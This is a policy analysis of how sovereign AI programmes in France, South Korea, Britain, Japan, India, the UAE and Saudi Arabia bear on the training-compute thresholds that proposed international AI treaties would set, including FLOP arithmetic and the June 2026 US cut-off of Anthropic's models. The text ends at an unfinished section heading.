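# Sovereign AI programmes in fast-follower states and the treaty thresholds they would favour

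## Training thresholds, treaty proposals and the states behind the frontier

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have computing power, AI models or both that no foreign government or company can withdraw. France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are all paying for some version of it. None of them is home to a frontier developer, a company that makes the most capable models, and all such companies are currently American or Chinese. All seven states would have a stake in an international treaty limiting advanced AI, because most drafts of such a treaty depend on a threshold, the amount of computation in a training run above which duties or prohibitions begin. A threshold low enough to restrain the American and Chinese leaders may well restrict the national projects too, whereas a high one would leave room for them. No government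 has named a number it would accept, so the evidence for what each would prefer comes from the training runs it plans, the laws it has passed, its diplomatic record and its dependence on foreign chips and models.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful attempts), it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as its developer wants. Both stages consist of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and each operation counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Large runs today take between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

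Regulators count FLOP partly because the total is one of the few facts about a model that a developer can work out before training, from the number of chips it has reserved and for how long. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities at that stage. The total is also a rough guide to ability, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them start from training compute. They add that compute is practical to regulate because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so an authority can find them, count them and deny people access to them.

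Scaling laws are observations about past models, and the researcher Sara Hooker, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that this makes compute a poor stand-in for risk. Experts also disagree about whether to count only pretraining or to include post-training and the compute a model uses once in service. Scholefield and colleagues still consider compute thresholds necessary as a first filter for finding models worth a closer look.

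Crossing a threshold can have three consequences. The mildest is reporting, where the developer must tell an authority about the run, as President Biden's 2023 executive order required above 10^26 FLOP. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before it starts; Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should refuse service to any firm without a licence. A cap forbids the run outright. A treaty can use all three at different levels, and the effect of a threshold depends on which one it triggers. A cap at 10^25 FLOP could end a national project that could continue under a reporting requirement at the same figure.

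### From chips to FLOP

Governments announce chips and money, and treaties would count FLOP. One formula connects the two:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak operations per second is the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a real run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assuming 35% utilisation and 90 days (7.8 million seconds) for every country makes their figures comparable.

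A stock of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, has a combined peak of 10^19 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it would deliver about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP over three months (7.8 million seconds). That is the largest training run a national project could attempt with those chips in that time, and few projects would give every chip to one model for three months.

The example is close to a real case. Nvidia's H100, the chip the industry uses as its unit of capacity, performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and one H100 therefore yields about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP in that time takes about 3,700 H100s, and a run of 10^26 takes about 37,000. Up to a point, developers can use fewer chips by training for longer, so a 180-day run needs half as many.

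Governments often quote the speed of their national computers in 8-bit operations, while the calculations above use 16-bit speeds. A chip can handle numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it completes more operations per second with fewer bits. On older Nvidia chips the 8-bit speed is usually twice the 16-bit speed. On Nvidia's new Rubin chips it is 4.4 times as high, according to the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Suppose a ministry announces a machine that performs 10^19 operations per second. If that is a 16-bit speed, the total is the 2.7 × 10^25 operations of the worked example, which is above the European Union's line of 10^25. If it is the 8-bit speed of Rubin chips, the total at 16 bits is about 6 × 10^24, which is below the line.

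*Largest AI Data Center*, a data insight by the research institute Epoch AI, converts every chip into H100-equivalents using 8-bit speeds, which makes the newest chips look more powerful. Treaty drafters would have to specify the precision in the text, and they have not agreed on one.

### The numbers on the table

The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers. France had a large part in the bargaining that produced this number. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), of 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Models above it count as frontier models, and their developers have obligations concerning catastrophic risk and safety incidents. South Korea also has a compute threshold in statute. None of these laws caps the size of a training run.

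Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds and stricter requirements. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would require monitoring and approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and all training above 10^24 FLOP.

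At the lowest limit, a developer would have to give its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. About four H100s running for 90 days reach that limit. Reaching the ban at 10^23 FLOP would take about 37 H100s. That ban matters to any state that plans to adapt a foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to its own language and law instead of training one from scratch. Reaching the outright ban at 10^24 FLOP takes about 370 H100s. At the price Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, that hardware would cost under $12 million, which all seven states could easily afford.

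The draft sets its threshold low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and setting it too high could be fatal. The threshold is also meant to fall just below recent strong models such as DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. As algorithms improve, a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model in a few years than it does now, so a limit that looks severe today will become less restrictive. To slow that down, the draft also restricts research, including research on training methods that need much less compute, on training spread across many sites and on more efficient AI chips. A state planning its own chip industry would find these research restrictions at least as hard to accept as the FLOP limits.

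To enforce the ban, any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move into a monitored facility. A limit of 16 is low enough because, by the formula, a cluster of that size produces about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days and would need more than five and a half years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) set the same upper limit two years earlier. Its Moratorium Threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Its Danger Threshold, above which developers must show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits, is 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 exceeds in about a month. The treaty bans the possession and use of models above the Moratorium Threshold as well as new training, whereas the MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. A state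 that signed Miotti's text would therefore have to switch off much of the AI its economy depends on, even if it had never trained a model. The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading large parts of a modern training run would not count, and a second draft would need to change the definition.

Scholefield and colleagues follow their review with a proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty that does not specify a numerical threshold. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. They would examine any model above it at intervals during development, and if they found the risk unacceptable, the governments in the treaty would have to make sure that work on the model paused. This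 would resemble a licence that an institute can suspend midway. Britain, Japan and France were among the first to create such institutes, and under this treaty they would help to set the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council would make these decisions unanimously. Its initial members would be the United States and China, though the drafters expect that other states with special leverage might join.

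The table sets the main lines side by side. The last column uses the standard assumption of 35% utilisation and 90 days.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence above it | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | Safeguards and audits | 1, in about a month |
| MIRI | 10^22 | Monitoring and approval | 4 |
| MIRI | 10^23 | Ban on post-training | 37 |
| MIRI and Miotti | 10^24 | Ban on training; for Miotti also on possession and use | 370 |
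| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | 3,700 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and incident duties | 37,000 |

Other proposals fall in between. The campaign group PauseAI suggested a threshold of 10^25. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would let only a joint international laboratory train above 10^23, and would cap all training, including the laboratory's, at 2.5 × 10^25.

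A treaty's initial threshold would change over time, and the drafters disagree about the direction. Miotti expects the signatories to lower his thresholds at yearly conferences in Geneva, as better algorithms make small runs more dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies a limit that rises in steps as the world becomes better prepared. He looked for a model in arms control and environmental treaties but found none that set out the conditions under which the treaty would end entirely. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. For a country that hopes to reach 10^25 FLOP in a few years, the direction of change may matter more than the initial threshold.

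### How large the leading runs are

A threshold restrains the leaders only if their training runs cross it. Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of training runs, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, many models soon exceed any fixed threshold. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33. The first above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027.

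Most of the 33 are American. The others are of more interest for a treaty, and they are smaller than one might guess.

| Developer's country | Model | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| United States | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative |
| China | GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| China | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 |
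| France | Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| China | Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain (Aramco) | 1.1 × 10^25 |

On these figures, the largest Chinese run is less than twice the size of the largest French one. A threshold that covered Zhipu but not Mistral would have to fall between 2.1 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimates are not precise enough to separate the two reliably. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, and in tests against models of known size this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list also stops at mid-2025, and the Chinese runs have very probably grown since. Still, the table gives little support for a single threshold with the two leading states above it and everybody else below. At least in 2025, the publicly known runs would have allowed a threshold with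 only American companies above it.

Newer evidence suggests that the leaders' training runs are smaller than the trend implied. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported, from a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN, Kaplan also said that many used "considerably less" and that the total includes reinforcement learning. Some of the best models in the world would thus fall below the threshold in California's law.

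The disclosure covers most Claude models, but the biggest may be well above the line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the model took around 10^27 FLOP. Dangerous abilities may also still need large runs. Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a rival using those methods would still need about 10^26 to match it.

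Mistral's known run was within a factor of five of 10^26 FLOP, so the gap in raw compute between it and many leading models is modest. They differ in training method, which FLOP counts don't measure. A threshold low enough to restrain Anthropic's efficient models would be very close to the size of the runs that a well-funded national project in one of the seven states would want to make.

The seven states are further behind in hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The seven states share the remaining 18% or so with the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that one American site, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. By the standard formula, it could complete a training run of about 1.9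 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about 90 times the compute used to train Mistral Large 2. China is also far behind at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Fast followers and the law they have made

France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are fast followers because each trains or plans to train its own general-purpose models and none has a frontier developer. The term is narrower than "AI middle power". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) counts as a middle power any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how models reach its market. Kenya and Brazil meet that definition, although neither has a large-scale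 national model. The paper uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier, which makes France a borderline case, since Mistral trains and releases its own models but falls below the threshold on published estimates.

Their mapping covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, with data to 30 July 2026, and is the best available picture of what states outside the two leaders have enacted. They examined primary legal texts provision by provision in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction places a binding duty on a model's developer to have it evaluated. Many have created bodies that test models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on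 what it finds.

Most of the binding duties fall on firms that buy, deploy or host AI systems, often under regulators that already supervised them for other reasons. Prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do. Schwab and colleagues attribute this pattern to the fact that each state has to govern models built abroad by companies it cannot license or tax.

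This limits what domestic law can reveal about treaty preferences. A government that has never imposed binding rules on model developers has never had to choose a threshold, and the absence of one doesn't show whether it wants no threshold, wants a high one or hasn't thought about it. When a fast follower has adopted a numerical threshold, as South Korea has, that choice therefore deserves more weight than most strategies and guidance documents.

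### Where diplomacy stands

No states are negotiating a threshold treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist yet, and they offer it as something to have ready when it does. In MIRI's outline of the steps toward a treaty, the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits on training.

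The pressure for restraint in 2026 has come largely from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development. That same month, President Trump rejected a slowdown proposed by AI companies, so the United States is very unlikely to sign a cap for now. A British plan to pursue international rules through the G20 is one of the few efforts led by a fast follower.

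The companies have meanwhile begun to discuss limits that are not based on FLOP. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and hold at each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had caught up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits, including that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. A loss limit would reflect the better methods that a FLOP count misses, but it would be a voluntary commitment by individual companies, and the fast followers would have no part in setting it.

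MIRI's draft treaty would give fast-follower states little role at first, though MIRI takes them seriously as competitors. It estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. The draft would therefore bring other states in later by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning those that refuse to join.

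## Why a fast follower might want a high threshold or a low one

A fast follower negotiating a threshold would want both room to build its own models and protection from the leaders' much larger ones. Which matters more depends on what the government plans to train, what it buys from abroad and how dangerous it thinks the largest models are.

### The case for a high threshold

The most obvious reason to want a high threshold is that it leaves room for national projects. How much room a state needs depends on what the chips are for, and *Datacenter Delusions*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, ranks the possible goals by ambition. The least ambitious is to do only the most sensitive inference (the running of a trained model) at home, for example on confidential records or in the control of a power grid. The second is to do all inference at home, because AI output cannot be stockpiled like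 oil and any interruption does immediate harm. The third is to train specialised models on military or industrial data that must stay secret, which Leicht thinks might take more compute than domestic inference or less. The fourth is to train frontier models, and the most ambitious is to have so much compute that the country sells the surplus abroad.

A country that only wants to run models trains nothing large, so a training cap would not restrict it. Rules that put chips under inspection, as MIRI's draft does for clusters larger than 16 H100s, would still apply to its data centres. For a country that trains specialised models, MIRI's ban on larger post-training runs matters most. Only a country aiming at the frontier needs a threshold as high as the leaders' own runs. An exporter has customers who train large models, so it would lose business under any cap on their runs, even if it trains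 nothing itself.

Leicht doubts that most middle powers are aiming at any of these goals. Writing after the American chip deal with the UAE in May 2025, he found that most national projects were heading for roughly 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, and that few planned ambitious training. By the standard formula, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 500,000 could complete one of about 1.4 × 10^27. Such a country could train a model above the thresholds in European and Californian law even if it has no plans to, and its government might want a high treaty threshold to keep that option open.

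A low cap could also lock in the current leaders' advantage. Suppose a treaty forbids new training runs above 10^25 FLOP but, like MIRI's draft, lets companies keep using their existing models. American companies would keep models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, along with the data, skills and income that came with them. They could also use those models to train better small ones, a technique called distillation. A fast follower that arrives later could never train a 10^26 FLOP model. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly this way, and states outside its privileged group have complained for decades. Miotti's proposed ban on possession would avoid this problem but hurt states that import models.

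Licensing would burden small projects most, because much of the work in an application (documents, security upgrades, outside audits) is likely to be about the same for a run of any size. Suppose each application costs $10 million. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $116 million, so the licence adds about 9%. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the chips cost about $11.6 billion and the licence adds less than 0.1%. A fast follower may object even more to inspections like those in MIRI's draft, which would open its work to its two strongest competitors.

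Finally, a state's preference may depend on the models it imports. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If they are right, a cap on the leaders holds back frontier AI, the input that matters most to everyone else. A writer at the research group Forethought goes further and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI. A government that took this advice would have little reason to demand a cap on American companies.

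The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, ridicules the idea that all economic value will depend on frontier models, and says that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen its capture. If she is right, importers would lose much less from a cap.

How much importers lose also depends on where the cap is set. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and every Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Importers would go without the very largest models and their successors. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out successors to almost everything they now buy.

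### The case for a low threshold

The opposite case rests on harm that crosses borders. If a company in California or Hangzhou trained a model that was very good at breaking into computer systems, criminals could get hold of it and knock hospitals offline in Lyon or Pune. The French and Indian governments would have had no power to license the training run, because it took place under another country's law. They could regulate how firms at home use AI, but criminals abroad would ignore those rules. A limit in the country where the model was trained might have helped, but imposing one would require a treaty.

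Governments already feel exposed in this way. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) links middle powers' anxiety about cybersecurity to leaps in AI models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes foreign governments as afraid of missing the benefits of advanced AI while bearing the brunt of its harms. The argument is stronger for anyone who thinks that developers could lose control of a superhuman system and that human extinction could follow. A middle power is too weak to win the race or stop it, so its survival depends on how well a foreign company controls its models and on how a foreign government uses the power they bring.

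A cap would also stop the gap in training compute from widening. Suppose a state trains at 10^25 FLOP while the leaders train at 10^27, which is 100 times as much. If the leaders' runs grow fivefold a year and the state doubles its own each year, the gap reaches 250 times after one year, 625 after two and about 1,560 after three. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the gap falls to ten times at once, and the state closes it in a little over three years. Differences in training method would remain. If the leaders get three times as much ability from each FLOP, a state that reaches the cap is still behind, but only by a factor of three.

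The gap matters more if AI takes over AI research. In the scenarios of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a study of how states would behave without international limits, the best AI then also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. A fast follower that believed this would expect no later chance to catch up, so freezing today's ranking would seem much less of a loss.

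Common rules might also give smaller states a say they now lack. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that most of the world has little part in how AI is built, tested and governed. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed nothing of significance when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Gideon Rachman's column in The Straits Times, *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). A treaty could let other governments see inspection reports and vote on revisions, depending on its text. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal would give them far more say at the start than MIRI's would.

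### The June 2026 cut-off

The cases for a high threshold and a low one both depend partly on how reliable foreign suppliers are, and every importer got new evidence on this in June 2026. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, for general use. It had recently announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government cut off their access.

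On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards.

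American users regained access first. In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. An Anthropic update that day lists both models as restored, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos was going to selected American organisations, with foreign partners to follow after more talks with the government.

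The US Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short of its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners for a time, at the government's request.

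Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* that Austria had urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic. In Britain, Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that the government could not rely on allies and had to build more of its own technology. These were bids for access or independence, not calls to limit training.

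Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the alarm was excessive. He argues that the US government reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that using this tool to coerce allies would be self-destructive because it means ordering America's most profitable companies to stop selling. But he also reports that when the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, its senior digital official asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, and got nothing.

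The episode strengthens the case for a threshold high enough to let states build their own models, since a state with a usable one would have lost less in those 18 days. It also weakens one objection to a low threshold, that a treaty could deprive a state of foreign models, because those models are worth less if Washington can already cut them off. But a compute cap would not prevent cut-offs. The order named two models and was not based on their training compute, and under a cap of 10^26 FLOP the US government could just as easily withhold a model trained with 9 × 10^25. A state that cares mainly about access would do better to bargain for an access guarantee in the treaty than for a particular threshold.

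### The acceptable range

So far the two arguments pull in opposite directions, but they need not conflict over an actual number. Call the state's largest planned run R, the leaders' runs L and the threshold T. The state keeps its project and restrains the leaders whenever

R < T < L

The state's acceptable thresholds lie between the size of its own planned training run and the size of the leaders' runs. If it plans a run of 10^25 FLOP and the leaders train at 10^27, a cap at 10^26 falls in the middle of this range. The leaders would have to make their runs ten times smaller, while the state could still carry out its planned run.

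In practice a state has less room, because many leading models took less than 10^26 FLOP and estimates of undisclosed runs can easily be off by a factor of 2.2. A cautious state would want the threshold to be at least that factor above its own training runs and below the leaders'. With leaders at 10^27, it could accept a wide range of thresholds, from 2.2 × 10^25 to about 4.5 × 10^26. With leaders at 10^26, the upper limit falls to 4.5 × 10^25, only about twice the lower limit.

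### What closes the range

If a fast follower seriously plans to catch up, within a few years there may be no threshold that restrains the leaders without also restraining it. A treaty lasts longer than a training run, so the state needs a threshold above the runs it hopes to make by the time the treaty ends. Suppose the leaders' runs are now about 10^27 FLOP, and the state's runs start at 10^25 and grow fivefold a year. After two years the state wants 2.5 × 10^26, so the cap has to lie between that and 10^27. After three years it wants 1.25 × 10^27, and any cap that allows this also allows runs of the leaders' present size. If the state's runs only double each year, they reach 8 × 10^25 after three years, still below a cap of 10^26.

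More efficient training moves the range instead. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Two years later, a run at the cap of 10^26 produces a model that would once have taken 9 × 10^26, nearly the model the cap was supposed to prevent. To keep forbidding the same ability, the treaty would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the state's planned run.

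The compute a state needs also falls, though. A national model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train now takes about 1.1 × 10^24, so a state content with that model has as much room under the cap as before. A falling threshold does constrain a state that wants to use all its chips to train the best model they allow. The effect depends on whether the government wants a model of a certain quality or wants to stay competitive. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because within a few years it permits dangerous models and the treaty no longer protects anyone.

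Beliefs about risk can also leave no threshold that works. Let D be the amount of training compute at which models become too dangerous to build. Preventing those models requires T to be no higher than D, and a state can keep its project only if T is above R. If D is 10^24 and R is 10^25, no threshold does both. MIRI's draft is based on roughly this belief. A government that shared it would have to cancel its own programme, so a government with a programme of 10^25 FLOP has reason to hope, and perhaps to persuade itself, that D is much higher. Better evidence about dangerous abilities could settle the disagreement about D, but bargaining over the threshold could not.

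The leaders may refuse a cap at 10^26, which appeals to a fast follower because it would restrict only the leaders. President Trump has already rejected a slowdown. Without the United States and China, a cap at 10^26 would restrain nobody, and a cap at 10^24 among the seven alone would end their projects while leaving the leaders free, which is worse for the seven than no treaty. A fast follower can therefore safely accept a low threshold only if the treaty does not take effect until both leaders ratify it. Even leaders willing to accept a cap might prefer one low enough to hold the followers back too, so as not to lose their position to the next country in line.

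Few middle powers have much to bargain with. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that some specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Such a state could make its cooperation depend on the leaders signing the treaty. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the leaders alone but that a group can keep some independence. Plans for joint action are based on this reasoning.

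### How the consequence changes the answer

The argument so far assumes that the threshold is a cap. If crossing it triggers something milder, a fast follower can accept a lower threshold and may even want one.

| Consequence | Cost to a fast follower | Benefit to it | Threshold it would probably favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Disclosing its own runs | Notice of the leaders' runs | Low, even below its own runs |
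| Licensing | Delay, expense and dependence on whoever grants the licence | Outside control of the leaders' runs | Just above its own runs, or lower if its own institute helps to grant licences |
| Cap | The whole project, if the cap is below it | A firm limit on the leaders | Inside its acceptable range, or no cap at all |

A fast follower might want a low threshold for reporting because reports take little work and the information is useful. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, American developers can voluntarily offer their strongest models to the US government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Other governments have no comparable right to early notice, but a treaty could give them one. With a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a national project would have to fill in some forms, and its government would learn about every large run in the world if the treaty shared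 the reports among its members.

The licensing threshold a fast follower prefers depends largely on who grants the licences. If Washington and Beijing decide, it wants the threshold well above any run it plans. If an international body decides and the state's own experts have a seat, the threshold could be lower, though the fixed costs remain. A treaty could combine mandatory reporting from 10^25 FLOP, licensing from 5 × 10^25 and a ban above 3 × 10^26. A run of 2 × 10^25 would then be subject only to reporting. A state could therefore sincerely call for a "low threshold" while opposing any low cap, so a statement that doesn't specify what crossing the threshold would trigger is very weak evidence of what the state would sign.

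### Speed of progress and the frontier premium

Whether the case for a high or a low threshold is stronger also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues reduce this to two variables, how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. These give four scenarios, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. They add that the variables are not fully independent, since a technology that rewards huge amounts of compute may produce both rapid progress and a large lead.

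In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a few build systems that others cannot copy, because compute brings dramatic gains and the developers have learned to block distillation. The United States then has the reason and the ability to keep the best systems for itself, and Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June episode as an early sign of this. The case for a low cap is strongest here because the gap widens quickly, the harms come from abroad, and the imports a state would give up under a cap are ones it would probably lose anyway. But the leaders would also have the most reason to refuse a cap. The case for building at home is emotionally strong too, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve very little.

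If progress is slow and the gap with the leaders is small, a government can adapt a cheap open model and lose little. It has less to fear from the leaders and less to gain from restraining them, so the burden of licensing and inspection matters more, and a high threshold, or only a reporting requirement, looks best. If progress is slow but the gap is large, imported frontier models are valuable and there is time to catch up, which are both reasons to keep the threshold high as long as the supplier keeps selling.

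Thresholds work least well when progress is fast and the gap between leaders and followers is small. Dangerous abilities then reach cheap models soon after expensive ones, so a cap that covers only the leaders' training runs gives little protection. A government worried about safety would want a threshold low enough to cover everyone, itself included, and the acceptable range would be of little use to it.

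People disagree about which combination describes 2026. Reiners says Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run, which implies a small gap. But foreign governments reacted to the loss of Mythos and Fable as though they had no good substitute. These can be consistent if the gap is small for ordinary office work and large for something like cyber defence, in which case a government's view will depend on which use it mainly has in mind.

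### Four kinds of evidence

The same four kinds of evidence apply to each state, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | Announced model sizes, chips on order, the largest feasible run in 90 days | Governments announce chips more often than runs, and ambitions can exceed budgets |
| Domestic law | A compute threshold in statute, and the duties above it | A law that asks for paperwork says little about support for a cap |
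| Diplomatic record | Summit positions, institutes, conduct in earlier treaty talks | Praise for limits costs nothing while the leaders refuse them |
| Dependence | Who supplies the chips, cloud services and models, and on what terms | It can make a state want independence or make it follow its supplier |

A state's planned training runs deserve the most weight, since they set the lowest cap it could accept without cancelling any of them. Its domestic law shows roughly where its officials think the serious risks begin, and its diplomacy shows whether it favours binding rules.

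Dependence is the hardest of the four to interpret. Chatham House thinks it unlikely that middle powers can develop national models without outside input, and considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on proprietary ones. It also distinguishes states that align themselves with one superpower from those that hedge by using several suppliers. It calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. An aligned state may support whatever threshold its patron supports, while a hedging state has more freedom to disagree. When a government's speeches and spending conflict, the spending is usually the better guide. A state that has ordered chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to sign a cap of 10^25, even if its diplomats have called for restraint.

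## France and the EU's 10^25 threshold

France is the only one of the seven states that has bargained with other governments over a compute threshold in binding law, the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. France first tried to keep binding duties on models out of the Act, then accepted the threshold on the understanding that the European Commission would keep revising it. The duties are much weaker than a cap, so the episode is an imperfect guide to how France would behave in treaty talks. It is still the closest precedent, because the French company Mistral was small in 2023 and growing quickly towards the threshold.

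### How compute got into the AI Act

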